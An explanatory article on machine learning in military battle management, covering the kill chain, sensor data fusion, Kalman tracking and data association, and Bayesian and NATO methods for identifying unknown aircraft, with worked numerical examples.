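# Machine Learning in Battle Management: Data Fusion, Track Priority and the Risk of Deception

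## Battle management and the place of machine learning in it

Battle management is the direction of forces during combat. The people who do it keep track of what is happening, decide what matters most, and assign aircraft, ships, sensors or weapons to deal with it. In the US Air Force, specialists called air battle managers do much of this work, some of them aboard large radar aircraft such as the Airborne Warning and Control System (AWACS).

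Computers have helped to draw the picture for decades. Machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples rather than from a programmer's written instructions, is a newer addition, and the case for it rests mainly on speed and volume. RAND, a research institute that advises the US military, lists faster decisions, more capacity for large and mixed data sets, and more efficient use of staff among the potential benefits for Air Force command and control. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made a related case in the 2010s in *Distributed Battle Management*, a programme description. It argued that battle managers often had no automated help in understanding a fast-changing situation, and that in a future war they might also lose the communications that let them share what they see. Both arguments are based on need, and whether machine learning meets that need depends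 on the step of the work.

### From a radar echo to a decision

Suppose a coastal radar picks up a signal that may be an echo from an aircraft, a flock of birds or rough water, or may be electrical noise in the receiver. Signal-processing software compares the signal's strength with the background before passing it on as a report, which gives little more than a time and a position. On the antenna's next sweep, the radar picks up another signal a short distance away. The software treats both as coming from the same object and starts a track, the system's running estimate of that object's position, motion and identity. Each further report updates the track.

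Other sensors add to the track. A second radar detects the object from another angle, and a passive receiver picks up signals the object sends out. Data fusion combines these reports into one estimate. It helps only if the reports are genuine and concern the same object. An opponent can cause false reports by spoofing, which means sending fake signals that a receiver processes as real.

The track now has a position, a height and a speed, but the object has not been identified. Identification estimates what the object is and whose it is. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes three levels of identification: whether the object is friend, foe or neutral, what type of platform it is, and, where possible, its intent, which may be inferred from evidence such as its course relative to friendly forces. Type and intent both affect how urgently the object needs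 attention. Priority classification gives each track a rank or class that determines how soon it gets attention or resources. In this case, the aircraft does not answer an electronic identification query, follows no civil air route and has turned toward a friendly ship. A civil aircraft with a broken transponder and a navigation problem could do the same, but these facts together are enough to raise the track's priority.

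The battle manager now opens this track, one of many on the screen. Staff or software set out courses of action, which are proposed sequences of steps to meet the commander's aim. The options are to keep watching the aircraft, point a better sensor at it, call it by radio, send fighters to look at it, or prepare to shoot. The commander chooses to send fighters.

Military doctrine divides this sequence, the kill chain, into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means detecting something that might matter, and fixing means confirming what it is and locating it precisely enough to permit an engagement. An airliner should be ruled out at the fix step. In the third step, the staff track the object continuously, and if the sensors lose it they may have to fix it again, or even find it again. In the target step, they choose the effect they want and the means to achieve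 it, check the plan against the rules of engagement, the law of war, the no-strike list and the likely harm to civilians, and obtain approval. The last two steps are engaging the target and assessing the results.

The U.S. Air Force wants staff to work on several steps in parallel, because a fleeting target may allow only minutes. It also notes that when the aircraft that detects a target can also attack it, the "target" and "engage" steps may not require lengthy coordination and approval. Checks for a wrong identification happen largely in those two steps, so shortening them leaves less time for someone to catch the mistake.

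Since 2022 the Air Force has divided command and control more finely, into 52 subfunctions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each represents one decision and the information it requires. "Perceive actionable entity" covers whether an object of interest should become a target, "match effectors" covers the choice of the best available weapon, and "generate battle courses of action" covers the plan. The Air Force hopes to acquire a separate piece of AI software for each. Officials told FedScoop, for *Air Force develops new model for battle management*, that the Air Force made this division because industry had been demonstrating tools based on flawed or outdated ideas of how battle management works, and that such tools could have led commanders to make bad decisions faster. The work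 is still experimental. At a September 2025 event described in the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, developers were writing prototypes alongside serving personnel.

### The levels of data fusion

Engineers usually describe the same sequence with the JDL model, which sorts the problems of data fusion into levels. The model is named after the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a committee that the US armed services set up in the early 1980s to coordinate their research. The committee's data fusion group drew up the model later that decade.

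| Level | What it estimates | For the unknown aircraft | Steps it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, signal | Signals and their features in raw sensor data | Is the echo more than noise? | Detection, before a report reaches any track |
| 1, object | Position, motion, type and identity of one object | Where is it going, and what is it? | Combining reports into tracks; identification |
| 2, situation | Relations among objects | Is it flying with others? Is it closing on the ship? | Context for identification and ranking |
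| 3, threat | Likely consequences for one's own forces and aims | Could it harm the ship, and how soon? | Ranking by priority; comparing courses of action |
| 4, process refinement | How well the system itself is working | Is the track good enough, or should another radar look? | Directing sensors and processing |

The original version had no level 0. Its developers added one in a revision of the late 1990s and widened level 3 from "threat" to "impact". Steinberg, one of those developers, puts threat assessment, the analysis of courses of action and the prediction of outcomes in level 3. Level 4 has never fitted well. In *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* (2004), Llinas, Bowman and colleagues moved it out of fusion and into resource management, arguing that sending a sensor somewhere is an action, not an estimate. By the same reasoning, predicting what would happen if the fighters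 took off belongs to level 3, but ordering them to take off is not part of fusion.

Llinas and colleagues point out that, despite the levels' numbering, a system need not work through them in order, and one object can be the subject of levels 0 to 3 at once. The unknown aircraft is at once a pattern of echoes, a track, perhaps a member of a formation, and a possible danger to the ship. Steinberg, Blasch and Llinas (2023), in *Evolution of the JDL Model*, treat the model's authority lightly ("We made it up") and add that machine learning methods may skip levels and infer a situation directly from measurements. If software goes straight from raw data to "attack developing", a person may have no track or identification to inspect.

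### What a trained classifier does

Identification is a typical use of a classifier, a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers train it on examples whose class is known, using an algorithm that adjusts the program's parameters to bring its outputs closer to the known answers. The trained classifier takes a description *x* of a new object. For a track, *x* may be a short list of numbers such as speed, height and rate of climb. For a camera, it is the image's pixel values. The classifier then outputs a score for each class, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, and many designs scale the scores to add up to one.

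A classifier can assign an input only to the classes its designers listed, unless they also provide for "none of these". An aircraft of an unlisted type still receives scores that add up to one, and one class may score far above the rest. A high score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because it means only that the input resembles the training examples of that class more than those of the other classes, and the input may not resemble any of them closely.

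To turn scores into alerts, designers choose a threshold *t*, and the system flags every track whose score for "hostile" is *t* or more. A false alarm is a harmless object flagged as a threat, and a miss is a threat that the system fails to flag. Lowering *t* reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both, the designers need better sensor data or a better classifier. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error would do, and designers can't determine it from the training data. A warship's captain has good reason to want a higher threshold in a busy shipping lane in peacetime than under missile attack.

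Both errors also occur earlier, during detection, before the system tries to identify an object. Noise can be mistaken for an echo and start a false track, and a real aircraft's echo can be too faint to detect. The system cannot classify or rank an object that has no track, however good its classifier is.

### Rules, statistics and learning

Programs did all these jobs before machine learning, using methods that engineers could write out in full. A rule-based program applies rules written by experts, for example that a track which keeps to a civil air route and answers with a valid code is probably an airliner. Such rules are common in identification and threat ranking. A statistical method starts from an explicit mathematical model of how objects move and how sensors err. The Kalman filter, the standard example in tracking, predicts where an object should be when the next report arrives,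 then combines the prediction with the report and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. A learned method derives the relation between input and output by fitting to examples, and even its developers may not be able to state that relation.

The right method for a step depends a good deal on the data. Sensor fusion typically works with low-dimensional data, as Erik Blasch notes in *Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence for Sensor Data Fusion* (2021), whereas the newer learned methods aim at high-dimensional analysis. A position and a velocity are a handful of numbers, and physics describes well how they change. No one has a comparable equation for telling pictures of bombers from pictures of airliners, so machine learning has the clear advantage there. Blasch does not expect machine learning to displace the older models, which he thinks are necessary for structure, explainability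 and repeatability.

Researchers now propose machine learning for every level of data fusion. *Data fusion information group (DFIG) model meets AI+ML* (Blasch, Sullivan and colleagues, 2022) assigns learned methods to data reduction at level 0 and to the assessment of objects, situations and impacts at levels 1 to 3. For control at level 4, it proposes reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and reward. Burns (2021) reports that a team working on naval air and missile defence drew up criteria for each function of the kill chain and used them to match particular AI methods to particular functions. Both studies identify where a method might fit, but they are not evidence that it works there in combat.

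A single step can also combine old and new methods. Garza (2022), in *COTS AI/ML Technology for Data Fusion and Track Management*, describes a Kalman filter with an added learned component that used the sensors' measurement errors to improve predictions. The training data came from a simulation, where the true position of every object is known. Garza claims only that such models may be usable in real situations in the future. This caution is warranted because simulated sensors make only the kinds of errors their programmers anticipated.

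### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision support system is software that informs or recommends while a person keeps the formal decision. A prominent example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which brings sensor data and targeting work together on one platform. An autonomous weapon usually means one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Both can use the same classifier, but they differ in what happens to its output, which could appear as a red symbol on a screen or go to a launcher as a target.

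The US Air Force describes its aim for battle management as decision support. *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, an official account by Brown, sets out an arrangement in which software analyses large amounts of data and makes recommendations, while human operators take the final decisions, which call for moral judgement and a grasp of context. Brown also allows that machines can make decisions in specific areas. This is less exceptional than it sounds, because by the time an operator chooses among three options, software may already have determined that the echo was real, that two reports came from the same object, that the object was probably a fighter and that it had higher priority than its neighbours. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the Air Force's list of subfunctions, told DefenseScoop that these services would run "behind the glass, mostly transparent to them",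 meaning that the operators would hardly see them at work.

When a system is classed as "decision support", a person formally makes the decision, but how much that person really decides remains open. Military writers distinguish a human in the loop, who must approve any action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who supervises and can step in. AFCEA's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* discusses both in connection with the Air Force's experiments. Neither arrangement by itself protects against automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

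### Why priority matters

A battle manager can examine only a few tracks closely at a time, and sensors are scarce too. The U.S. Air Force expects that commanders may have to divert sensors from other uses to confirm what a newly detected object is, and someone must judge whether the object is worth it. The Air Force sorts targets that come up during an operation into four categories, which go through the same steps and differ only in relative priority. The highest category is time-sensitive targets, for which the joint commander is willing to divert sensors and weapons from other work. The lowest category covers any other targets commanders think are worth pursuing, but pursuing them must not take resources from anything ranked higher. Commanders also use "time-sensitive" for targets that are important but not urgent, such as an enemy headquarters, which causes problems.

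A track's rank thus affects how much anyone will learn about it. If the unknown aircraft ranks high, it gets a second sensor, a radio call and perhaps a pair of fighters, which will probably expose a wrong label. If it ranks low, it may get none of these, and without new information its label will stay the same and its rank is unlikely to rise. Misses therefore tend to stay hidden longer than false alarms, which use up attention but are usually exposed by it. This is an inference from how doctrine allots sensors, not a finding from a documented case, and a system could reduce the effect by re-examining low-ranked tracks at intervals. Otherwise, on a crowded day, nobody may ever look at the tracks near the bottom of the list.

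## Combining sensor reports into tracks

Tracking software builds every track on a battle manager's screen by repeating one cycle. When a sensor delivers new reports, the software predicts where each known object should be, rules out reports too far from a prediction, assigns the remaining reports to tracks, and corrects each track with its report. It starts new tracks for reports that fit no existing one and deletes tracks that have gone too long without a report. Engineers have understood the correction step since the 1960s. Assigning reports is harder, and so is combining tracks from several platforms that may have used the same data.

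### Prediction, gating and update

A prediction needs a motion model, which is an assumption about how the object moves between reports. The simplest model assumes constant speed and course. No aircraft holds these exactly, so the software adds uncertainty at every prediction to allow for wind and small manoeuvres. The software expresses uncertainty as a variance, the expected squared error. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is easier to picture because it is in kilometres.

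In a range-only version of the earlier example with the coastal radar and the unknown aircraft, the software predicts a range *x* of 40.0 km with a variance *P* of 0.09 km², a standard deviation of 0.3 km. The radar reports a range *z* of 40.6 km with a variance *R* of 0.16 km², a standard deviation of 0.4 km. The difference between the report and the prediction, 0.6 km, is called the innovation. Errors in both contribute to it, so its variance is *P* + *R* = 0.25 km².

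The software first checks whether the report could plausibly belong to this track. It divides the squared innovation by the innovation variance:

0.6² / 0.25 = 1.44

If the models of motion and sensor error are right, a gate of 6.63 on this normalised square keeps 99% of the true reports. Here the gate reaches about 1.3 km on either side of the prediction, and the report falls well inside it. When a radar measures both range and bearing, the gate becomes an ellipse and the 99% limit rises to 9.21. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) says that in dense traffic such a gate can cut the candidate reports for a track from dozens to a handful. A run of high values can also reveal a failing sensor or a wrong motion model, and the same test can be used to check for deception.

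The Kalman filter then calculates a gain *K*, the fraction of the innovation to add to the prediction:

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*) = 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36

new estimate = *x* + *K*(*z* − *x*) = 40.0 + 0.36 × 0.6 = 40.22 km

new variance = (1 − *K*)*P* = 0.64 × 0.09 = 0.058

The estimate moves just over a third of the way towards the report, because the prediction was less uncertain than the report. The new standard deviation, 0.24 km, is smaller than either of the old ones. The formula for the new variance does not contain the report's value, so the variance falls by the same amount whether or not the report agrees with the prediction, and whether it came from this aircraft or another. A wrong report that passes the gate therefore makes the track less accurate while lowering its stated uncertainty.

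The calculation also depends on knowing when the sensor took its measurement. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers a kilometre in four seconds, so a report delayed four seconds by a slow data link may place the aircraft up to a kilometre from its current position, yet could still pass a 1.3 km gate. Gammelli and colleagues describe a remedy in which the software keeps a short history of estimates, inserts the late report at the time of measurement, and recalculates everything after it.

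An aircraft that turns hard departs from a straight-line prediction and may leave the gate. An interacting multiple model filter handles this by running several motion models at once and giving more weight to whichever has recently predicted best. *Unsupervised LiDAR-Based Multi-UAV Detection and Tracking Under Extreme Sparsity* (Khosravi, Ventura and Basiri, 2026) uses three models for small drones, intended for hovering, cruising and evasive flight.

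### Assigning reports to tracks

Suppose the same radar sweep also produces a report at 39.8 km. Both reports lie inside the gate, but the aircraft could have caused only one of them. Three families of methods handle this ambiguity differently.

Nearest-neighbour association picks the report with the smallest normalised square. Here it picks the report at 39.8 km, which has a value of 0.16, compared with 1.44 for the other report. When several tracks compete for several reports, the global version finds the set of pairings with the smallest total distance. The method is fast and works well when objects are far apart. However, the stated variance is just as low when the method picks the wrong report.

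Probabilistic data association weights both reports by how likely each is to be the right one. The likelihood falls with the normalised square *d*² as exp(−*d*²/2). If one of the two reports is right, the weights are 0.65 for 39.8 km and 0.35 for 40.6 km. The variance also grows to account for the difference between the reports. Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) calculates the weights for neighbouring tracks together, so that no report counts in full towards more than one track.

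Multiple-hypothesis tracking postpones deciding which report belongs to a track. It keeps one version of the track for each plausible assignment and drops the unlikely ones as later reports come in. If the next two reports lie near 40.3 km, the version that used 40.6 km becomes more likely. Two plausible choices at every sweep produce more than a thousand possible histories after ten sweeps, so the software has to prune them.

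| Method | The track after this sweep | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 39.93 km, variance 0.058 | Hides the doubt about its choice |
| Probabilistic | 40.03 km, variance 0.076 | The blend may lie between two objects, where there is nothing |
| Multiple hypothesis | 39.93 km and 40.22 km, both kept | Heavy computation, and a delay before the picture settles |

Khosravi and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour assignment with JPDA in a flight simulator, where the true identity of every drone was known. Their four scenarios ranged from drones that stayed more than 5 m apart to drones that repeatedly crossed paths within 3 m of each other. The average number of identity switches, in which a track jumps from one drone to another, fell from 4.4 with nearest-neighbour assignment to 1.6 with JPDA. Neither method uses machine learning, so much of the possible improvement in crowded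 scenes may come from choosing a better classical method.

### Starting and ending tracks

A report that fits no existing track may come from a new object or from noise. The software starts a tentative track and usually confirms it only after a set number of reports within a set number of sweeps, such as three in five. Under that rule, if noise puts a report in the right place on one sweep in ten, a false track has less than a 1% chance of confirmation. A real object that the radar detects on nine sweeps in ten is confirmed 99% of the time, but a faint one detected on six sweeps in ten is confirmed only 68% of the time.

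These figures assume that noise on one sweep is independent of noise on the next, but at sea it often isn't. Sweeney, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* that spurious detections lasting several sweeps can start false tracks. The detection threshold must also be low enough to pick up weak targets, which lets more of this clutter through.

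When a confirmed track receives no report, the software moves it forward using only the motion model. The track's variance grows, which widens its gate. If the predicted variance of the aircraft's range rises from 0.09 to 0.84, the gate extends twice as far, to about 2.6 km on either side of the prediction. The wider gate makes the software more likely to recover the aircraft after missed reports, but also more likely to assign another aircraft's report to the track by mistake.

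Tracking software must eventually delete a track that stops receiving updates. *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026) describes a road-vehicle tracking system that deletes a track after more than 50 missed updates in a row, or about five seconds. A five-second limit would be useless for a long-range radar whose antenna turns once every ten seconds, so designers have to set the limit for each sensor.

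### Combining tracks from different platforms

A ship, an airborne radar and a ground station may each hold part of the tactical picture. If they all send raw reports to one centre, it can run a single filter over all the data. This gives the most accurate result, but it takes the most bandwidth and makes the picture depend on one site. Alternatively, each platform can build its own tracks and send those. *Data Fusion & Resource Management (DF&RM) Dual Node Network (DNN) Association Hypothesis Evaluation* (Bowman, 2020) compares five ways of sharing data. It lists only the sharing of raw measurements as free of correlated track errors without further processing, and lists that method as needing the most bandwidth.

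Correlated errors matter because the usual fusion formula assumes that each estimate is independent. Suppose the ship sends its track of the unknown aircraft, with a variance of 0.058, to an airborne radar that has not detected the aircraft. The airborne system reports the track as its own, and the report reaches the ship. If the ship's software treats this report as a second, independent estimate, it halves the variance to 0.029, although no sensor has made another observation. After three such round trips, the stated variance is 0.007, but the real error is unchanged.

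The track is now overconfident. Leaving aside the uncertainty that each prediction adds, the gain for the next radar report is about 4% instead of 26%, so the report will barely change the track. If the aircraft turns, the track will fall behind it, and after a few sweeps the genuine reports may lie outside the gate. Double counting can also inflate the evidence about what an object is.

A loop like this is only the most obvious cause of correlation. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) also lists shared starting estimates, overlapping observations and common motion models. Two platforms that both assume a straight course will make much the same error when the aircraft turns, even if their radars have nothing in common.

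The standard remedy is covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann published in 1997. For two estimates with variances *P*₁ and *P*₂, it calculates the fused variance *P* from

1/*P* = ω/*P*₁ + (1 − ω)/*P*₂

and averages the two positions with matching weights. The software chooses ω, a number between 0 and 1, to make the fused uncertainty as small as possible. Because the two weights add up to one, evidence that both estimates contain cannot count more than once in total. If each input's own variance is honest, the fused variance does not understate the error, whatever the correlation.

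Covariance intersection gives a less precise result than ordinary fusion. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Ordinary fusion gives a combined variance of 0.5, which is right if the estimates are independent, and covariance intersection gives 1. For a single quantity such as range, the result of covariance intersection is never more precise than the better of the two inputs.

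Covariance intersection helps more when the sensors have different strengths. If one radar has a variance of 0.1 from north to south and 1 from east to west, and a second radar has the reverse, covariance intersection with ω = 0.5 gives about 0.18 in each direction, which is far better overall than either radar alone. Ordinary fusion would give about 0.09, so if the radars are independent, covariance intersection doubles the variance unnecessarily. The larger variance also widens the gates, so more reports are candidates for each track.

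Whether covariance intersection is worth using depends on how strong the correlation is. In a simulated stress test, *Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (2026) raised the correlation between two tracks step by step, with 5,000 samples at each level. Fusion that assumed independence became steadily more overconfident, while covariance intersection stayed cautious. Averaging the two tracks and their variances was similarly cautious. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) proposes a less cautious rule because it finds the covariance intersection bound very conservative.

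Platforms can avoid the loss by sending only what their own new measurements add to a shared starting estimate. Gammelli and colleagues show that for two drones with separate measurements, the sum of these additions exactly matches what a centre with all the raw data would calculate. But every platform must start from the same estimate, which is hard to guarantee when links fail in combat.

A record of each track's origins could also help a receiving system recognise its own data when it comes back. STANAG 4676, a NATO standard for exchanging tracks, can record which sensors a track came from and which tracks were merged to form it, as Arévalo Nogales (2024) explains in *Multiplatform sensor fusion*.

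### Where machine learning enters

Within tracking, machine learning has its clearest advantage in detection, which works on images and radar maps. Sweeney and colleagues, with funding from Australia's defence department, compared a learned detector with a classical one on simulated radar maps of the sea. The learned detector was a transformer, a neural network that weighs every part of its input against every other part. The classical detector set its threshold from the average clutter in neighbouring cells. Both passed their detections to the same tracking filter, so any difference in the results came from detection.

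Each test sequence had 50 maps and three moving targets, with echoes averaging 3, 5 or 8 decibels above the clutter, or roughly two to six times its level. The transformer produced lower tracking errors, averaged over 100 runs, at all three strengths. At 3 decibels the classical detector rarely found all three targets, even when the researchers gave the tracking filter the targets' starting positions. With no targets present, the transformer did not reduce false tracks, and the classical detector did better when the filter had preset starting positions. The transformer was also slower, taking 0.66 seconds per map against 0.27.

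This is good evidence that a learned detector can help with faint objects in clutter, but the conditions favoured it. The team trained it on simulated maps whose targets had the same three strengths as those in the test. The targets also stayed well apart, so the experiment did not test how the system copes with ambiguous assignments.

Learned detectors also depend on how much data an object provides. Khosravi and colleagues chose a method that needs no training for their laser scanner, because a small drone more than 10 m away returned only one or two points per scan. The learned detectors they reviewed had performed well on road data, where an object returns dozens or hundreds of points.

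A neural network can learn typical paths from past tracks and predict an object's next position. *IMM-based Multiple Object Tracking using a State Prediction Neural Network* (2026) adds a learned predictor to three standard motion models for road vehicles and runs all four in one interacting multiple model filter. In principle, this design is also sensible for military use, because the physical models remain available if an aircraft moves in a way the training data did not include.

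Learned association usually considers similarity as well as distance. In camera data, a network can turn each image of an object into a list of numbers that describe its appearance, and the software can compare these lists when two objects cross. *Radar Tracker* (2025) applies a similar idea to radar. It uses position alone at short distances, adds a learned similarity score at longer ones, and makes no assignment beyond a set limit. At sea, software must match ships' own position broadcasts with radar tracks. *NavEYE* (2026) says that learned methods can represent this data better but are difficult to run in real time aboard ship, since they need many labelled examples and a lot of computing power.

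Some researchers have replaced the whole tracker with a neural network. *Next Generation Multitarget Trackers* (2021) compared a transformer with two of the best statistical trackers in simulation. The transformer was competitive, and it outperformed them on the more complicated tasks. The simulation used known models of motion and sensing, and the researchers left open what would happen if those models were wrong, as they are likely to be for an opponent's aircraft.

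Statistical trackers have kept improving. *PiVoT* (2026) introduces one that had lower overall error than two established methods on six simulated data sets. In the two simplest scenes, one of the established methods missed fewer objects and produced fewer false ones, but it took more than 500 times as long. *Joint Data Association and Tracking for Surveillance Radar Using Gaussian Processes* (Westerkam and Pedersen, 2026) presents a method that fits a flexible curve to an object's path while estimating which sensor reports belong to that object. It reports better results than a Kalman filter over a large range of detection probabilities, though only for a single target.

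Machine learning can also estimate how much to rely on a sensor. Arévalo Nogales of Airbus trained a model on the differences between past sensor measurements and the positions that ships broadcast. The model predicts a measurement's likely error from conditions such as the weather and the time of day, and it correctly predicted that cameras do worse when facing the sun. These predictions matter most for ships that don't broadcast, because operators have no reported position to compare the measurements with.

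### How tracks go wrong

A ghost track is a track that corresponds to no real object. It can come from clutter or from a report that the software failed to match with its true track. Stricter detection and confirmation rules suppress ghosts but also lose real objects. In real flights, Khosravi and colleagues tried several settings on 628 scans in which a drone was visible. A setting that required four points found the drone in 28 scans and gave no false alarms. Another setting accepted a single point but checked for consistency over time. It found the drone in 189 scans and gave 58 false alarms.

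A broken track is one object that appears as several tracks in succession. For example, an aircraft flies behind a hill or turns sharply, and the software deletes its track, then starts a new one when reports resume. The new track may lack the old one's history, identification and priority. Some systems revive a dormant track when a report appears near its last position, but this can attach the old identity to a different object. Reassigning track numbers is also risky because people may still associate a number with the earlier object, as happened before the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988.

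If two radars are slightly misaligned, or their clocks are out of sync, their reports of the same aircraft may fall outside each other's gates and produce duplicate tracks. Staff would then see two aircraft instead of one, which could change how they interpret the aircraft's purpose. Software can block new tracks that start too close to an existing one, but this may hide the second aircraft in a tight formation.

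Swapped tracks are harder to notice. When an airliner and a fighter pass close to each other, the software may assign each one's reports to the other's track. After they separate, both tracks follow real aircraft smoothly and the innovations are small, so the filter shows no sign of an error. Each track keeps any identification made before the crossing, which now applies to the wrong aircraft.

Common measures of tracking quality give little weight to identity switches. The error score in *PiVoT* combines position error, missed objects and false objects, but has no term for switches. Multi-object tracking accuracy counts a switch as one error, the same as a missed detection on one scan. In simulations by Khosravi and colleagues, JPDA made 64% fewer identity switches than nearest-neighbour assignment, yet its tracking accuracy was 0.003 lower. A buyer who compared the two methods on that score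 alone would have chosen nearest-neighbour assignment, which made almost three times as many switches.

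## Identifying a track

Tracking software gives the battle manager a track's position, course and speed, but not its identity. The evidence for identity comes from sources that differ in reliability, often arrives minutes apart, and sometimes conflicts. Engineers combine it using either probabilities or a looser measure called belief. Trained classifiers now supply some of the evidence, but their scores are less suited to either method than they appear.

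### The evidence

Friend-or-foe interrogation is the most direct source of identification. A ship or radar station sends a coded query, and equipment aboard a friendly aircraft answers with a valid code. A valid answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Silence is much weaker evidence and cannot confirm an enemy, because a light civil aircraft or a friendly aircraft with a fault may also fail to answer.

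| Evidence | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Friend-or-foe reply | A friendly identity | Silence has many causes |
| Civil transponder messages | Name, type, route, country of registration | The sender supplies the content |
| Motion | Broad type from speed and height, intent from course | Many types fly at similar speeds |
| Radar signature | Type, from the object's length or rotating parts | It changes with the viewing angle |
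| Emitter signature | The radar or radio the object carries | Different platforms carry the same equipment |
| Imagery | Specific type | It is scarce and often late |
| Flight plans | A match with an expected civil flight | Aircraft leave their planned routes |
| Human reports | Type, markings, behaviour | The position or time may be vague |

Some of this evidence has to be interpreted before it can indicate allegiance. Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes how an Airbus system handles the position broadcasts that ships send to avoid collisions. If the system has no intelligence database aboard, it reads the three digits of the ship's identity number that show where the ship is registered, then looks up that country's allegiance. Owners often register ships abroad, so this is weak evidence of who controls a ship, even when the broadcast is genuine.

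### Combining evidence with Bayes' theorem

Bayesian identity fusion starts with a prior, the probability that a track is hostile before anyone considers the evidence about it. Each piece of evidence then contributes a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the track is hostile than if it is not. The calculation is simplest in odds, the probability of "hostile" divided by the probability of "not hostile":

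new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 10% of the tracks in an area are hostile, so the prior odds for the unknown aircraft are 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111. It does not answer the friend-or-foe query. If 95% of hostile aircraft and 19% of all others would fail to answer, the likelihood ratio is 5:

0.111 × 5 = 0.556, or a probability of 36%

The aircraft then turns toward a friendly ship. Suppose this is four times as probable for a hostile aircraft, and that it is independent of the missing reply:

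0.556 × 4 = 2.22, or a probability of 69%

The result depends heavily on the prior. The same two cues give 17% with a prior of 1% and 95% with a prior of 50%. Staff have to estimate the prior from what they know about the forces and civil traffic in the area, so two headquarters with identical sensors can reach different answers.

### Dependent evidence

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the cues are conditionally independent. This means that once the aircraft's true identity is fixed, one cue gives no further information about the other. Suppose a second ship also interrogates the aircraft and gets no reply. If the software applies the ratio of 5 again, without the motion cue, the result is:

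0.111 × 5 × 5 = 2.78, or a probability of 74%

This probability is higher than the 69% from two different cues, although the second ship adds very little information, because an aircraft with a broken transponder would fail to answer both ships. The correct second ratio compares only aircraft that have already failed to answer once. If 99% of the hostile ones and 90% of the others would fail again, the ratio is 1.1 and the probability rises from 36% to 38%.

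Platforms can also count the prior twice. Suppose one ship considers only the missing reply and reports a 36% chance that the track is a threat, while another considers only the turn and reports 31%. Both figures already include the 10% prior. If a third ship multiplies their odds, it gets 0.556 × 0.444 = 0.247, or a 20% chance. Counting the prior once gives the correct answer, 69%.

### The NATO standard

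NATO's standard for combining identification evidence is *STANAG 4162* (2009), which defines the Identification Data Combining Process. The 2009 edition, since superseded, has a chapter on fusion options for dependencies. As Bodenmüller describes the process, it has five main steps:

1. Software associates a source's output with a track and turns it into a declaration, such as "no reply received".
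2. A table called the source probability matrix gives the probability of that declaration for each kind of object the source can tell apart. These probabilities form a likelihood vector.
3. A second table translates the vector into classes common to all sources, such as own, enemy and non-aligned forces, each divided into civil and military.
4. The software multiplies the vectors from all the sources and applies Bayes' theorem, using a prior called the force mix ratio.
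5. A loss table converts the resulting probabilities into a recommended label, such as friend, neutral, suspect or hostile.

The standard is designed for platforms to exchange likelihood vectors. Military data links such as Link 16 usually carry only the final label, and Bodenmüller points out that a receiving platform then can't assess the basis for it. Stroscher and Schneider, in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, explain that the vectors contain no prior and that the prior enters the process only once. This prevents the error that produced 20% above but not the one that produced 74%, because two ships can still send separate vectors based on the same broken transponder.

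The loss table takes account of the harm each wrong label could do. Staff assign a loss to every combination of label and true identity, and the software recommends the label with the lowest expected loss. An invented table for the aircraft with a 69% probability of being hostile might look like this:

| Label | Loss if hostile | Loss if not hostile | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0 | 100 | 31 |
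| Suspect | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Neutral | 30 | 0 | 21 |

The software recommends "suspect". If the ship then comes under missile attack, staff may switch to a table that assigns a loss of 60 to labelling a real attacker "suspect" and 100 to labelling it "neutral". The expected losses become 31 for "hostile", 44 for "suspect" and 69 for "neutral", so the recommendation changes to "hostile", although the evidence and the probability are the same. Bodenmüller describes separate tables for changes such as a rise in the alert state or a track entering a self-defence zone. An operator who sees only the label cannot tell whether new evidence or a new table changed it.

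Published evidence of how well the process works is thin. Stroscher and Schneider tested a prototype in a German air control centre around 2000, using simulated and live data. They found the effect of imprecise priors acceptable when the sources were well understood, but warned that live data did not always match the specifications. Bodenmüller reports that results from Airbus systems matched operators' expectations, but gives no figures because of military restrictions. Matching expectations is weaker evidence than matching the tracks' true identities, because the same operators may have supplied the priors and loss values.

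### Dempster-Shafer fusion

Bayesian fusion needs a probability for every class, even when a sensor cannot tell some of them apart. Dempster-Shafer fusion lets a source assign belief to a set of classes without dividing it among them. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, uses an object's estimated maximum speed as an example. About 90% of the estimate's range of uncertainty fits fixed-wing aircraft and 10% fits a missile, so the software assigns 0.9 to the set "civil or military fixed-wing aircraft" and 0.1 to "missile". It doesn't divide the 0.9 between civil and military aircraft, because speed alone can't distinguish them.

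To combine two sources, the software multiplies each belief from one by each belief from the other and assigns the product to the classes the two beliefs have in common. If they have none, the product counts as conflict. Dempster-Shafer fusion discards the conflict and scales up the remaining values so that they sum to one.

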